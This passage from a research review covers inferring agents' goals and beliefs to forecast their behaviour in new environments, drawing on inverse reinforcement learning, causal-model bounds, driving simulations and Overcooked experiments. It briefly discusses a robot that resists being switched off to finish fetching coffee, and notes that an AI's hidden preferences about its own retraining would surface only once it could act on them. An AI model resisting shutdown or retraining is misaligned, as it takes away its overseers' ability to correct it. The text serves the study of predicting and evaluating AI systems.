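An observer who has seen behaviour in only one environment still has to choose a reward. Many methods pick any reward that fits the observed behaviour. Others look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the rewards that fit, but this policy can be overcautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead choose the policy with the smallest average loss over those rewards. They show that an observer can find it by planning with the average of the rewards, which they call the *centroid*.

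The set of fitting rewards has no outer limit, so they have to cut it off somewhere before they can take an average. A common choice is to allow only rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this favours some policies over others before the observer has seen any data. They choose limits that favour no policy, and get simple formulas for the centroid. If the agent always takes a best action, the centroid gives 1 to the action it took in each state it visited and 0 to the other actions there. If the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, the centroid is

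r(s, a) = log( π(a | s) / max π(a′ | s) )

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s. The agent's favourite action gets 0, and rarer actions get increasingly negative rewards.

Both formulas reward the agent for repeating what it did before. The first is almost the same as the reward one would construct to make any given policy optimal. So an observer who has only the record of the agent's behaviour, and no reason to prefer one policy to another, infers a goal that adds little to that record.

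Planning with the centroid still differs from copying the policy, because the planner accounts for the new dynamics. In the mouse's box with swapped wiring, the copied policy predicts left. Suppose that in the cheese room the mouse always repeated one of its two actions, though neither had any effect. The centroid gives that action a reward of 1 per step, and the algorithm gives every action in an unvisited state a reward of one divided by the number of actions, which is 0.5 here. Left is then worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and right is worth 9, so the forecast is that the mouse will press right. That is correct if the mouse wants cheese and wrong if it likes the left lever. The method makes the same forecast in both cases because the two mice leave the same record.

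Lazzati and Metelli compared the methods on a ten-by-ten grid. In the new environment, the four movement actions had the opposite effects. The directly copied policy, which moved at random in unfamiliar states, produced what they call "quite meaningless" behaviour. It also couldn't account for new constraints, such as forbidden cells. Planning with an arbitrary fitting reward produced behaviour largely unrelated to the original. Planning with the centroid took the agent back to familiar states, where it repeated familiar actions. They present these results as pictures of single policies, without scores, so they illustrate how the methods differ but don't establish which forecasts best. They also note that earlier researchers considered a similar reward, log π(a | s), and found it could lead to errors in new environments.

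### Wrong assumptions about rationality

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent gets from its goal to its actions. Skalse and Abate also work out which mistakes the observer can make about this and still infer the reward well enough.

A wrong value of β in the Boltzmann rule doesn't change the forecast, because the forecast depends only on the product of β and the reward. An observer who assumes half the true β will infer a reward twice as large. If the agent doesn't follow the Boltzmann rule but takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies in the original environment, although it may rank the other policies wrongly. By contrast, inference that assumes the agent always acts optimally is not robust to any error in that assumption.

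With any of these models, even the smallest mistake about the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to an error of 0.5 in the inferred reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. Engineers often choose a trained agent's discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to establish afterwards which value they used, so an outsider trying to infer the agent's goal may have to guess it. People don't seem to discount by a constant factor per step at all. These errors are again worst cases, and Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of rationality caused large errors in the inferred reward but better models reduced them.

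Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot learn both an agent's reward and its way of planning from its behaviour without further assumptions. They describe an agent as a reward R together with a *planner* p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy p(R), and any reward can produce that policy when paired with a suitable planner.

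It would be natural to choose the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that these three pairs are always among the simplest:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else;
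- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.

Every correct pair contains enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of these three pairs takes only a few more lines of code than the policy. A realistic account of a person would be longer, because it would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for something, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with examples but don't prove it. The argument also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.

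A fourth pair reverses the signs of both parts. Someone who wants to be healthy and plans well behaves exactly like someone who wants to be ill and plans as badly as possible, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. Watching the agent in more environments may not help to distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, such as the Boltzmann rule.

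This is a serious problem for a machine meant to give people what they want, because it might pursue the opposite. But a forecaster doesn't need to know which description is true, because reversing both signs leaves every prediction unchanged, in new environments as well as old ones.

The division between preferences and planning does matter if the agent's planning improves. Suppose a chess program never sacrifices its queen. It may assign the queen a higher value than anything it could win in return, or it may not search far enough ahead to find what a sacrifice would gain. Its moves are the same either way. But on a faster computer, where it could search further, it would start to sacrifice its queen only if the short search had been the reason. A forecast about a more capable version of an AI system can therefore depend on a distinction that the current version's behaviour doesn't reveal.

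### Observing the same goal in two environments

If the observer does know how the agent plans, a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition. They consider two agents with the same reward, which depends on the state and the action. The agents' environments have the same states and actions but different dynamics or discount factors. Each agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, so it behaves much as it would under the Boltzmann rule. The observer knows both environments and both complete policies.

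With only one agent, the observer can pick any value for each state and find exactly one reward that fits both those values and the policy. This leaves as many unknowns as there are states. With two agents, the same reward has to satisfy both sets of equations. The observer can then recover it, up to an added constant, if and only if

rank [ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states, I is the identity matrix, and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the probabilities of moving between states under action a in the first and second environments. The full matrix has one such block of rows for each action. Its 2|S| columns correspond to the unknown values of the states in the two environments. A rank of 2|S| − 1 means that the equations determine everything except the constant.

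The mouse's box has three states, so the rank would have to be 5, but the two wirings together give only 4. Watching the mouse under both wirings is still enough to tell the cheese reward from the lever reward. But the mouse never returns to the starting box, so we can't tell from its choices whether it enjoys pressing levers in general. Enjoying it wouldn't change what the mouse does under either wiring, but it would in a new box with a way back to the levers.

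A second discount factor can replace a second set of dynamics in identifying the reward, but only if the agent's actions affect enough of the environment. The exact condition is that the expected next-step value of every non-constant function of the state depends on the agent's action.

Some preferences stay hidden no matter how many environments an agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything the agent does. An agent that likes sunshine can't affect the weather, so its behaviour never reveals the preference. This would make a forecast wrong only if the agent gained some control over the weather. Similarly, an AI system's preferences about things it has never been able to influence, such as its own retraining, would stay hidden until someone gave it the means to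 act on them.

Restricting the candidate rewards, as Abbeel and Ng did with their weighted features, also reduces the ambiguity. Someone who assumes that the reward depends only on the mouse's location can reject the lever reward without a second environment. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward is easier to identify when it can depend on fewer features.

### From complete policies to recordings

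Real observers have only a limited number of recordings from which to estimate the agent's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank condition then doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward will carry over. Its example has two states, and the agent gets a reward of 1 in the second. In one environment, the agent's actions have no effect. In the other, one action in the first state makes a slight difference. Any difference satisfies the rank condition, but with one this slight, the agent's behaviour fits the opposite of its reward almost as well as the reward itself. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in the good state, but an agent with the opposite reward would leave whenever it could. A policy based on this mistake falls short by about 4.81, on a scale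 where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. Each environment has its own set of shaping changes that don't alter behaviour there. These sets are subspaces of the space of rewards, and the *principal angles* between them measure how nearly they overlap. If the angles are large enough, a reward that approximately fits both agents will transfer approximately to any dynamics. They also prove that a reward inferred from one agent transfers to environments whose dynamics are close enough to the original.

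This second result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that no change in dynamics is small enough to be safe, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large the rewards can be. The limit helps because a small change in the dynamics can reverse the forecast only when large rewards nearly cancel, as in the example of the mouse that loses 90 by pressing a lever. An observer who can reasonably rule out such rewards can trust a forecast for a slightly different environment, even after watching the agent in only one.

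### Choosing which environments to observe

If recordings are hard to collect and environments are easy to change, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer first watches the agent in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then always picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

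Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each observer learned from ten environments and saw 100 recorded runs. The researchers then measured how far each resulting policy fell short of the agent's own in the worst of 1,000 new environments. In one condition, the ten training environments differed from each other to a similar degree. In the other, some were much more unusual than others. The table gives the shortfall multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

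| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Robust imitation, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Inferred reward, environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, chosen after a first round | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Inferred reward, chosen from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With data from only one environment, inferring a reward did worse than cloning in both conditions. So a goal-based model needed varied observations to transfer better, and when the environments were unevenly varied, the observer's choice among them also mattered a great deal.

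Here, the shortfall in performance indicates how accurate the forecast is, which it usually does poorly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for agents of this kind, the shortfall equals a measure of the distance between the policy's behaviour and the agent's own. The test conditions still favoured inferred rewards, because the agents made choices exactly as the method assumed and the environments were small enough to solve without approximation.

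In a second experiment, the agent had to find its way to one of three goals in a maze, and the observer could choose which of 100 mazes to watch. An observer that chose the mazes from the start needed 20 recorded runs to reach the same accuracy as one that watched the mazes in turn for 100 runs. The selection method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the agent wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the places it could still reach.

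Villin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in any new environment, even one that wasn't on the observer's list. The bound has two parts. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recorded runs, apart from logarithmic factors. The second is a bias from any part of the reward that matters in the new environment but had no effect on behaviour in the observed ones. More recordings from the same environments don't reduce this bias.

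A goal-based forecast is therefore reliable only for changes whose effects depend on what the observed environments already revealed about the goal. Someone who has watched the mouse under both wirings can forecast what it will do if each lever opens the wrong door three times in ten, because its choice depends only on how the values of the two rooms and the two levers compare. The same observer can't forecast whether the mouse would come back to the levers through a new door, even after a thousand more runs. This is a reason to test AI systems in environments that vary in the ways deployment is likely to vary. Even then, the guarantees hold only if the agent knows how its environment works. An agent with the expected goal can still act unexpectedly if its beliefs are wrong.

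## Theory: predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observer knows how the agent expects its actions to turn out, and tries to infer what the agent wants. Bellot and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the observer knows what the agent wants but not its world model. The observer also knows that the agent always picks the decision it expects to serve its goal best, and has seen how every available decision turns out in the original environment, perhaps because the agent tried them all before settling on one. Even so, the observer often can't predict what the agent will do in a new environment.

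### Causal models, interventions and grounding

Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a *structural causal model*. The model lists the environment's variables and gives a rule for computing each one from other variables and from hidden factors, which have their own probabilities. An intervention replaces some of these rules and keeps the rest, as when someone other than the driver switches on the brake light.

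An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its world model gives the correct probabilities for everything that follows each of its decisions there. Two grounded agents can still disagree about the effects of an intervention that neither has experienced.

The *preference gap* between two decisions is the utility the agent expects from the first in the new environment, minus the utility it expects from the second. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. An observer who doesn't know the agent's world model can work out the lowest gap across all models consistent with the data. If that gap is above zero, the agent must prefer the first decision, and the observer can rule out the second.

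Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions.

### The medical AI and the second drug

The medical AI in the example chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1. Hidden factors such as fitness divide the patients into five equally common types. The second drug fixes blood pressure at 1 for every patient who takes it.

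The table shows each type's outcomes under two possible world models. In each pair, the first number is the outcome of treatment 0 and the second is the outcome of treatment 1, where 1 means recovery.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes, both models | Pressure fixed at 1, first model | Pressure fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
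| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit all the observed data and lead the AI to give ordinary patients treatment 1, so the observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned. For patients on the second drug, the first model assigns a value of 0.2 to treatment 0 and 0.8 to treatment 1, so the AI still chooses treatment 1. The second model assigns 0.8 to treatment 0 and 0.4 to treatment 1, so the AI switches to treatment 0.

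The data limit the possibilities a little. Types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, already have a blood pressure of 1. The second drug changes nothing for them, so every grounded model must make the same predictions about them. Treatment 0 cures one of the two types, which adds 0.2 to its value, and treatment 1 cures both, which adds 0.4. Nobody has seen the other 60% of patients with a blood pressure of 1, so the AI might believe that a given treatment would cure all of them or none. The value of treatment 0 can therefore be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and that of treatment 1 anything from 0.4 to 1.

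The smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the smallest in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are below zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Without any data, both figures would be −1.

### When the observer can rule out a decision

The first theorem in the paper gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when an intervention fixes some variables at known values. In a case as simple as this one, the observer can rule out treatment 0 if and only if

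p (r₁ − r₀) > 1 − p

Here p is the share of recorded patients whose blood pressure was already at the level the drug imposes, and r₁ and r₀ are their recovery rates under treatments 1 and 0. The left-hand side is the known advantage of treatment 1 among these patients, and the right-hand side is the largest disadvantage it could have among everyone else.

Prediction is therefore easier when the imposed condition was already common in the observed data. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, which is less than the right-hand side of 0.6. With the same recovery rates, the observer could have predicted treatment 1 if more than two thirds of the patients had started with a blood pressure of 1. If half or fewer had, no difference in recovery rates would have been large enough to allow the prediction.

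When the condition fails, there are always two grounded models that lead to opposite choices, so more data from the same environment will not help, but data from other environments can. For example, if an intervention fixes several variables, it helps to know that the AI is also grounded in environments where some of them were already fixed.

Sometimes the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the data. It helps somewhat if both the AI and the observer know how common each level of blood pressure is in the new population. Suppose the AI moves to a group of older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1. For those patients, the theorem guarantees only that the gap is at least −0.55 in favour of treatment 1 and −1 in favour of treatment 0. These bounds are not always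 the tightest possible, so the AI may be more predictable than they suggest.

### Weaker assumptions

No real AI system has perfectly accurate beliefs, and a system's goal may differ from the one the observer has in mind. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the bounds for the second drug under weaker assumptions.

| What the observer assumes | Smallest gap for treatment 1 | Smallest gap for treatment 0 |
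|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and wants recovery | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It wants something that accompanies at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |

In the last row, the AI has learned its own idea of health, which usually but not always matches the medical test that the observer relies on. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, both bounds fall to −1. An AI may also fail to distinguish options with close values. The observer can then rule out a decision only if the smallest gap exceeds some positive threshold.

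Knowledge of causal structure tightens the bounds. Suppose the observer knew that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, and that the AI's world model reflects this. The recovery rates of patients who already have a blood pressure of 1 would then apply to everyone on the second drug. These rates are 50% and 100%, so the AI would choose treatment 1. The assumption is false in this example, because a patient's type affects both blood pressure and recovery. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker version of the assumption, which need only hold after accounting for another measured variable, still tightens the bounds.

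All these bounds allow for every model that fits the data, however contrived. An observer who considers some models more plausible than others could assign probabilities to the AI's choices, as inverse planning does with goals, but the forecast would depend on those prior judgements. The bounds also assume unlimited data and an environment without feedback loops.

Bellot and colleagues don't use the AI's statements about its beliefs, because these may not match its actions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that attributing beliefs to language models can help predict their choices in one-off decisions, but leaves open whether this extends to other tasks.

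*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace, 2025) suggests that an agent's beliefs can be much harder to infer from its actions than its goals are. In its experiment, agents based on a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, were each assigned one of four motivations and one of nine belief systems, then moved around grid worlds. Trained classifiers used the agents' actions to identify the motivation correctly 98–100% of the time but the belief system at most 34% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. The agents may not have acted consistently on their assigned beliefs, which would have left less evidence of those beliefs in their actions.

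### Fairness and harm as the AI sees them

An observer might also want to know whether an AI believes that its decisions are fair. By one common definition, a decision is fair to someone if it would have had the same value for them in a different group, such as another sex or race. Suppose members of one group succeed 70% of the time after a certain decision. The AI's world model could imply any success rate from 0 to 100% for the same people if they had belonged to the other group, which is anywhere from 70 percentage points lower to 30 points higher.

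Bellot and colleagues prove that this range always includes zero and has a width of 1. So an observer can never establish from behaviour alone that an AI intends to be unfair, or that it is even close to fair, by this definition.

Behaviour reveals more about harm. Here, a decision harms a patient if the patient would have been better off under some default decision. In the ordinary population, treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%. With treatment 0 as the default, the AI may believe that treatment 1 cures everyone treatment 0 would cure, and so that choosing treatment 1 harms nobody. It may instead believe that the two treatments cure entirely different patients, and so that choosing treatment 1 harms 40%. In fact it harms 20%, all of them patients of type 3.

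In general, if the recovery rates are r₁ under the chosen treatment and r₀ under the default, the believed share of patients harmed must lie between max(0, r₀ − r₁) and min(r₀, 1 − r₁). The paper prints a different inequality, which can't be right under its definition of harm. If both treatments always worked, that inequality would imply that choosing one over the other harms everyone.

### What robust agents must have learned

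We were so uncertain about the medical AI's beliefs because we knew nothing about its competence outside the original environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that decides well under a large enough range of interventions must have learned an approximately correct causal model. The paper measures decision quality by *regret*, the amount by which the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. When regret is small, the largest possible error in the model is proportional to it, and an agent with no regret has an exact model, except in a few finely balanced environments.

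The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices by mixing interventions and finding where the choice changes. In the medical example, suppose the AI knows that a fraction q of its patients take the second drug, but not which ones. With the first model, it always chooses treatment 1. With the second, treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.2 among patients who don't take the drug and a disadvantage of 0.4 among those who do, so the AI switches to treatment 0 once q exceeds one third. An observer who finds this switching point can use it to calculate the disadvantage of 0.4.

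If the observer has good evidence that the AI's treatment choices are nearly optimal for patients on the second drug, the AI's private beliefs matter much less. The observer can then predict the AI's choice from a trial that shows which treatment works better for those patients. But before deployment, there may be neither a trial nor good evidence of competence.

Competence also narrows the prediction only when the choice makes enough difference. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a formula for a choice between two actions:

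regret = w (u₁ − u₂)/u₁

Here w is the probability that the agent takes the worse action, u₁ and u₂ are the chances of success with the better and worse actions, and regret is the agent's shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. If the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, an agent with a regret of at most 5% takes the worse action no more than about 7% of the time. If they are 0.8 and 0.78, the agent could take the worse action every time and have a regret of 2.5%.

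Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that affect its utility. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change them, such as a robot that moves objects around a factory. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent is told which intervention has occurred. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that must work this out from experience, and so must store their knowledge of the environment in memory. To predict such an agent, an observer may need to know what it has seen so far.

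### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can pursue many different goals in a single environment. For example, a robot might push a door that opens 30% of the time. It can meet its goal either by pressing a left-hand button and then having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or by pressing a right-hand button and then having the door open more than k times. A competent robot presses the right-hand button when k is small and the left-hand one when k is large, switching near k = 30, so its choices reveal how often the door opens.

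Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate any such probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of successive sub-goals in any goal the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 for n = 10 and 0.07 for n = 100. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned anything about how its environment works, and even its optimal behaviour doesn't determine these probabilities at all.

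This kind of competence doesn't solve the problem of the second drug. As Richens and colleagues point out, adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The two medical models give identical probabilities for blood pressure and recovery after each treatment, so an AI with either model could pursue any goal involving these outcomes equally well among ordinary patients. An observer could test the AI on thousands of such goals and still not know what it would do when the second drug fixed patients' blood pressure.

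Such tests also would not reveal what the AI believes about harm. Nayebi proves that even perfect performance on the test goals generally does not determine what an agent believes would have happened to the same individual under a different action.

### Agents that are not close to optimal

An agent that performs badly may have false beliefs, or it may have accurate beliefs and plan poorly. Richens and colleagues offer a partial solution for false beliefs. If the agent acts consistently on its own world model, their method recovers that model whether or not it is true. For instance, an observer might find that a robot believes a door opens 60% of the time. But the method can miss knowledge the agent has and fails to use.

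Randomness also limits what an observer can learn. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent allowed a larger shortfall could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin, and an observer would learn nothing about the door from its choices.

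An observer can recover a fairly accurate world model from an agent and still not know which goals the agent will fail to achieve. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but its choices still revealed the environment's probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

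Tests of an agent's intentions have the same problem. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe a robot that resists being switched off because it has been told to fetch coffee. By their definition, the robot intends to stay on if not resisting would be just as good once it was guaranteed to stay on anyway. An observer could test this by providing the guarantee and seeing whether the robot stops resisting. They prove that such a test agrees with the agent's own reasons if the agent remains optimal when its environment changes, and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. A robot that didn't understand the guarantee might keep resisting, and the observer could wrongly conclude that the resistance had nothing to do with the coffee.

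## Experiments that predict drivers, cooks and household agents with both kinds of model

Most of the proofs about inferred rewards assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019), a paper on human–robot interaction, tested how much that assumption matters. In its experiments, a robot car shared a road with a simulated human driver whose way of planning could be changed. The robot used a goal-based model of the driver, an input–output model or no model.

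### Merging in front of another driver

On a three-lane road, the robot car starts in the middle lane, ahead of the human driver. Two trucks further on occupy the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left. It earns the most reward by pulling in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. Letting the human pass first would lose time. To choose well, the robot has to predict how the driver would react to a manoeuvre it hasn't tried.

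The simulated driver plans five steps ahead and weighs distance from the other car, distance from the lane edges, forward progress, smooth control and staying on the road. It also knows the robot's plan in advance, which no real driver would.

- The goal-based robot assumes all of this and infers only the weights, by inverse reinforcement learning.
- The input–output robot uses a neural network to predict the driver's movements from both cars' recent movements and the robot's own plan.
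- The model-free robot doesn't predict the driver. It learns by trial and error which of its own actions earn reward.

Swamy and colleagues first trained both models on recordings of the driver alone on the road. With no further data, the robot using the goal-based model could merge in front of the human, while the robot using the input–output model waited. The two models predicted almost the same driving, but the input–output model predicted that the driver would carry on regardless of what the robot did. The goal-based model predicted that the driver would slow down to avoid hitting a car that pulled in.

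This early success was partly luck. Recordings of a driver alone on the road can't show how much the driver minds being close to another car, and the weight on that feature happened to come out above zero. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that if the starting value had been different, and there were no recordings of the driver reacting to another car, the goal-based robot would have done no better than the network.

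They then added recordings of the driver reacting to a robot that drove past at constant speed. This improved the goal-based robot but not the input–output robot, perhaps because the recorded reactions were mild and the merge required a strong one. Collecting new data while the robot drove, much as DAgger does, didn't help the input–output model either. The model predicted that the driver wouldn't react, so the robot never tried to merge and never recorded the reaction the model needed to learn. The input–output model matched the goal-based one only when it was also trained on data from a robot that could already predict the driver's responses correctly, and it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free robot needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

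### Eight drivers who broke the assumptions

In this first test, the goal-based model had the right features and the right account of planning. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways:

- One driver has blind spots.
- One swerves out of its lane as soon as the robot angles towards it.
- One plans a single step ahead instead of five.
- One wants more distance from cars in its own lane than from cars beside it.
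- One can accelerate and turn only half as sharply.
- One dislikes having a car in its blind spot, a preference the goal-based model has no feature for.
- One is slow and panics, stopping whenever another car is less than two car lengths behind.
- One is aggressive and tries to stay in front of the robot.

With little data, the goal-based robot earned more reward with these drivers. With more data, and with recordings from a robot that had an accurate model of the altered driver, the input–output robot matched the goal-based robot in most cases but never outperformed it.

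In the transfer test, both models learned from the original driver and then predicted the altered ones without retraining. Of the study's tests, this one is closest to a new situation, because the driver's own behaviour changes. The goal-based robot did better with the drivers that were short-sighted, slow, panicking or aggressive, or that had blind spots. Both robots performed as well as before with the driver that swerved early and the one that protected its blind spot, because these drivers behaved much like the original.

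### Accurate predictions and useful ones

These results measure the robot's reward, not the accuracy of its predictions. With the aggressive driver, the goal-based model wrongly predicted that the human would slow down a lot, so the robot merged in front and earned more reward than the robot with the network.

This happened because the robot planned only a few steps ahead. Suppose that merging in front of the aggressive driver loses 3 points over the next five steps and gains 10 points after that. A robot that predicts the driver correctly sees only the loss of 3 and decides to wait. A robot that wrongly predicts the driver will give way may expect a gain of 1, so it merges and ends up 7 points ahead. The wrong prediction made up for the short planning horizon. Swamy and colleagues say that this partly explains why the goal-based robot coped so well with the altered drivers, and that in another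 environment its prediction errors could make the planning worse. They expect input–output models to usually perform better, given enough of the right data.

An earlier version of the study used a different task, in which the robot started behind the human and had to get them to move out of its lane. Most wrong predictions still led to the correct plan in that task, and even random predictions were as useful as accurate ones.

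A company that wants a car to merge smoothly may reasonably care only whether a model is useful, but an evaluator who wants to know what an AI system will do needs an accurate model, and can't infer accuracy from how well a robot performs with it. Swamy and colleagues attribute the input–output robot's losses in the transfer test to poor predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which suggests that its model was inaccurate there. The test doesn't show that the goal-based model predicted well.

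A later driving study by Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, examined the predictions themselves. A planning-based predictor was much more stable than a neural network when conditions changed, though its predictions were only "decent-but-not-great". The planning-based predictor missed some of what drives human decisions, including the biases that make people depart from the best action, but the network could capture such details in ordinary traffic.

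They suggest using the network for common cases and switching to the planner for unfamiliar ones. Knowing when to switch is difficult. Two promising methods, comparing the predictions of several networks and modelling which inputs the training data covered, turned out to be potentially unreliable. Simpler methods, such as training a classifier to spot typical faults in the predicted paths, could do surprisingly well.

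### Cooks in Overcooked

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) uses Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and fetch a dish to serve it in. Developers often train an AI partner for human players by pairing it with a simulated human. The simplest simulated human is a policy cloned from recorded games.

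Knott and colleagues had about 30 recorded games for each kitchen. Such recordings contain few situations such as a counter crowded with spare dishes or a partner who has left the keyboard. Nothing in the training makes a clone act like a person in those situations, and its errors can compound and take it further into unfamiliar states.

Their alternative was a structured human model. At each step, this simulated cook lists the tasks that need doing, such as putting an onion in the pot or delivering a soup, chooses one and moves towards it. The researchers gave the model its goal and wrote the tasks in by hand. They used the recordings to fit how people depart from good play, including how far ahead the cook plans, whether it takes its partner into account, how often it pauses, and how often it takes an inefficient step under the Boltzmann rule.

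Knott and colleagues wrote tests for ten unusual situations in which the right response is obvious. They designed the tests to evaluate trained AI partners, but also ran them on both kinds of simulated human. For example, a player should pick up and deliver a finished soup left on the counter. If both players are holding the same kind of object, the one further from where it is needed should put it down. If the partner stands still, the player should take over the partner's tasks. The table gives the percentage of tests that the simulated humans passed.

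| What is unusual | Cloned human | Structured human |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the kitchen | 21 | 81 |
| The partner's behaviour | 45 | 74 |
| The partner's behaviour, recognisable only from earlier steps | 29 | 53 |

In complete games with a range of simulated partners, the two models had similar average scores, 71.8 for the clone and 77.7 for the structured model. Their difference in unusual situations therefore barely showed in ordinary play.

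However, the tests measure whether a simulated cook acts sensibly, not whether it acts as people would. If real players often forgot a soup on the counter, a good predictor of those players would forget it too and fail the test. Knott and colleagues didn't record people in the test situations, so the results show that the structured model is more competent there, but only suggest that it acts more like people.

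Training with the more competent simulated human also did little to improve the AI partners. An AI trained with one structured human handled unusual kitchen states better than one trained with a single clone, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers started every training game from a state in the human recordings. On the other measures, the AI trained with a structured human did about as well or worse. Training with twenty clones improved the AI's performance, while training with twenty structured humans either made no difference or made it worse, possibly because they varied too much for the AI to learn from. No trained AI passed more than 65% of the tests.

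*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) tested predictions of real people in the same game, using recordings of human pairs in three kitchens. A model that applied the Boltzmann rule to the goal of serving soup was no more accurate than random guessing in any kitchen. The players were almost certainly trying to serve soup, so the failure must have come from the model's account of how people pursue that goal.

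Pausing may be part of the explanation. When Knott and colleagues fitted their structured model to recorded games, the simulated cooks paused with a probability of about 0.6 at each step, because people can't think or press keys fast enough to act every time. Nothing in a plain Boltzmann model would predict these pauses.

The method in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* does better because it can learn a person's habits. It assigns probabilities to whole policies. If someone makes the same inefficient choice several times, policies that include that choice become more probable, and the model starts to predict it. The ordinary Boltzmann rule treats each inefficient action as a separate random error, so it keeps predicting the efficient action however often the person does something else.

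### ROTE: predicting with short programs

Jha and colleagues take the idea of habits further and leave goals out altogether, or at least don't require them. Their method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), predicts an agent in these steps:

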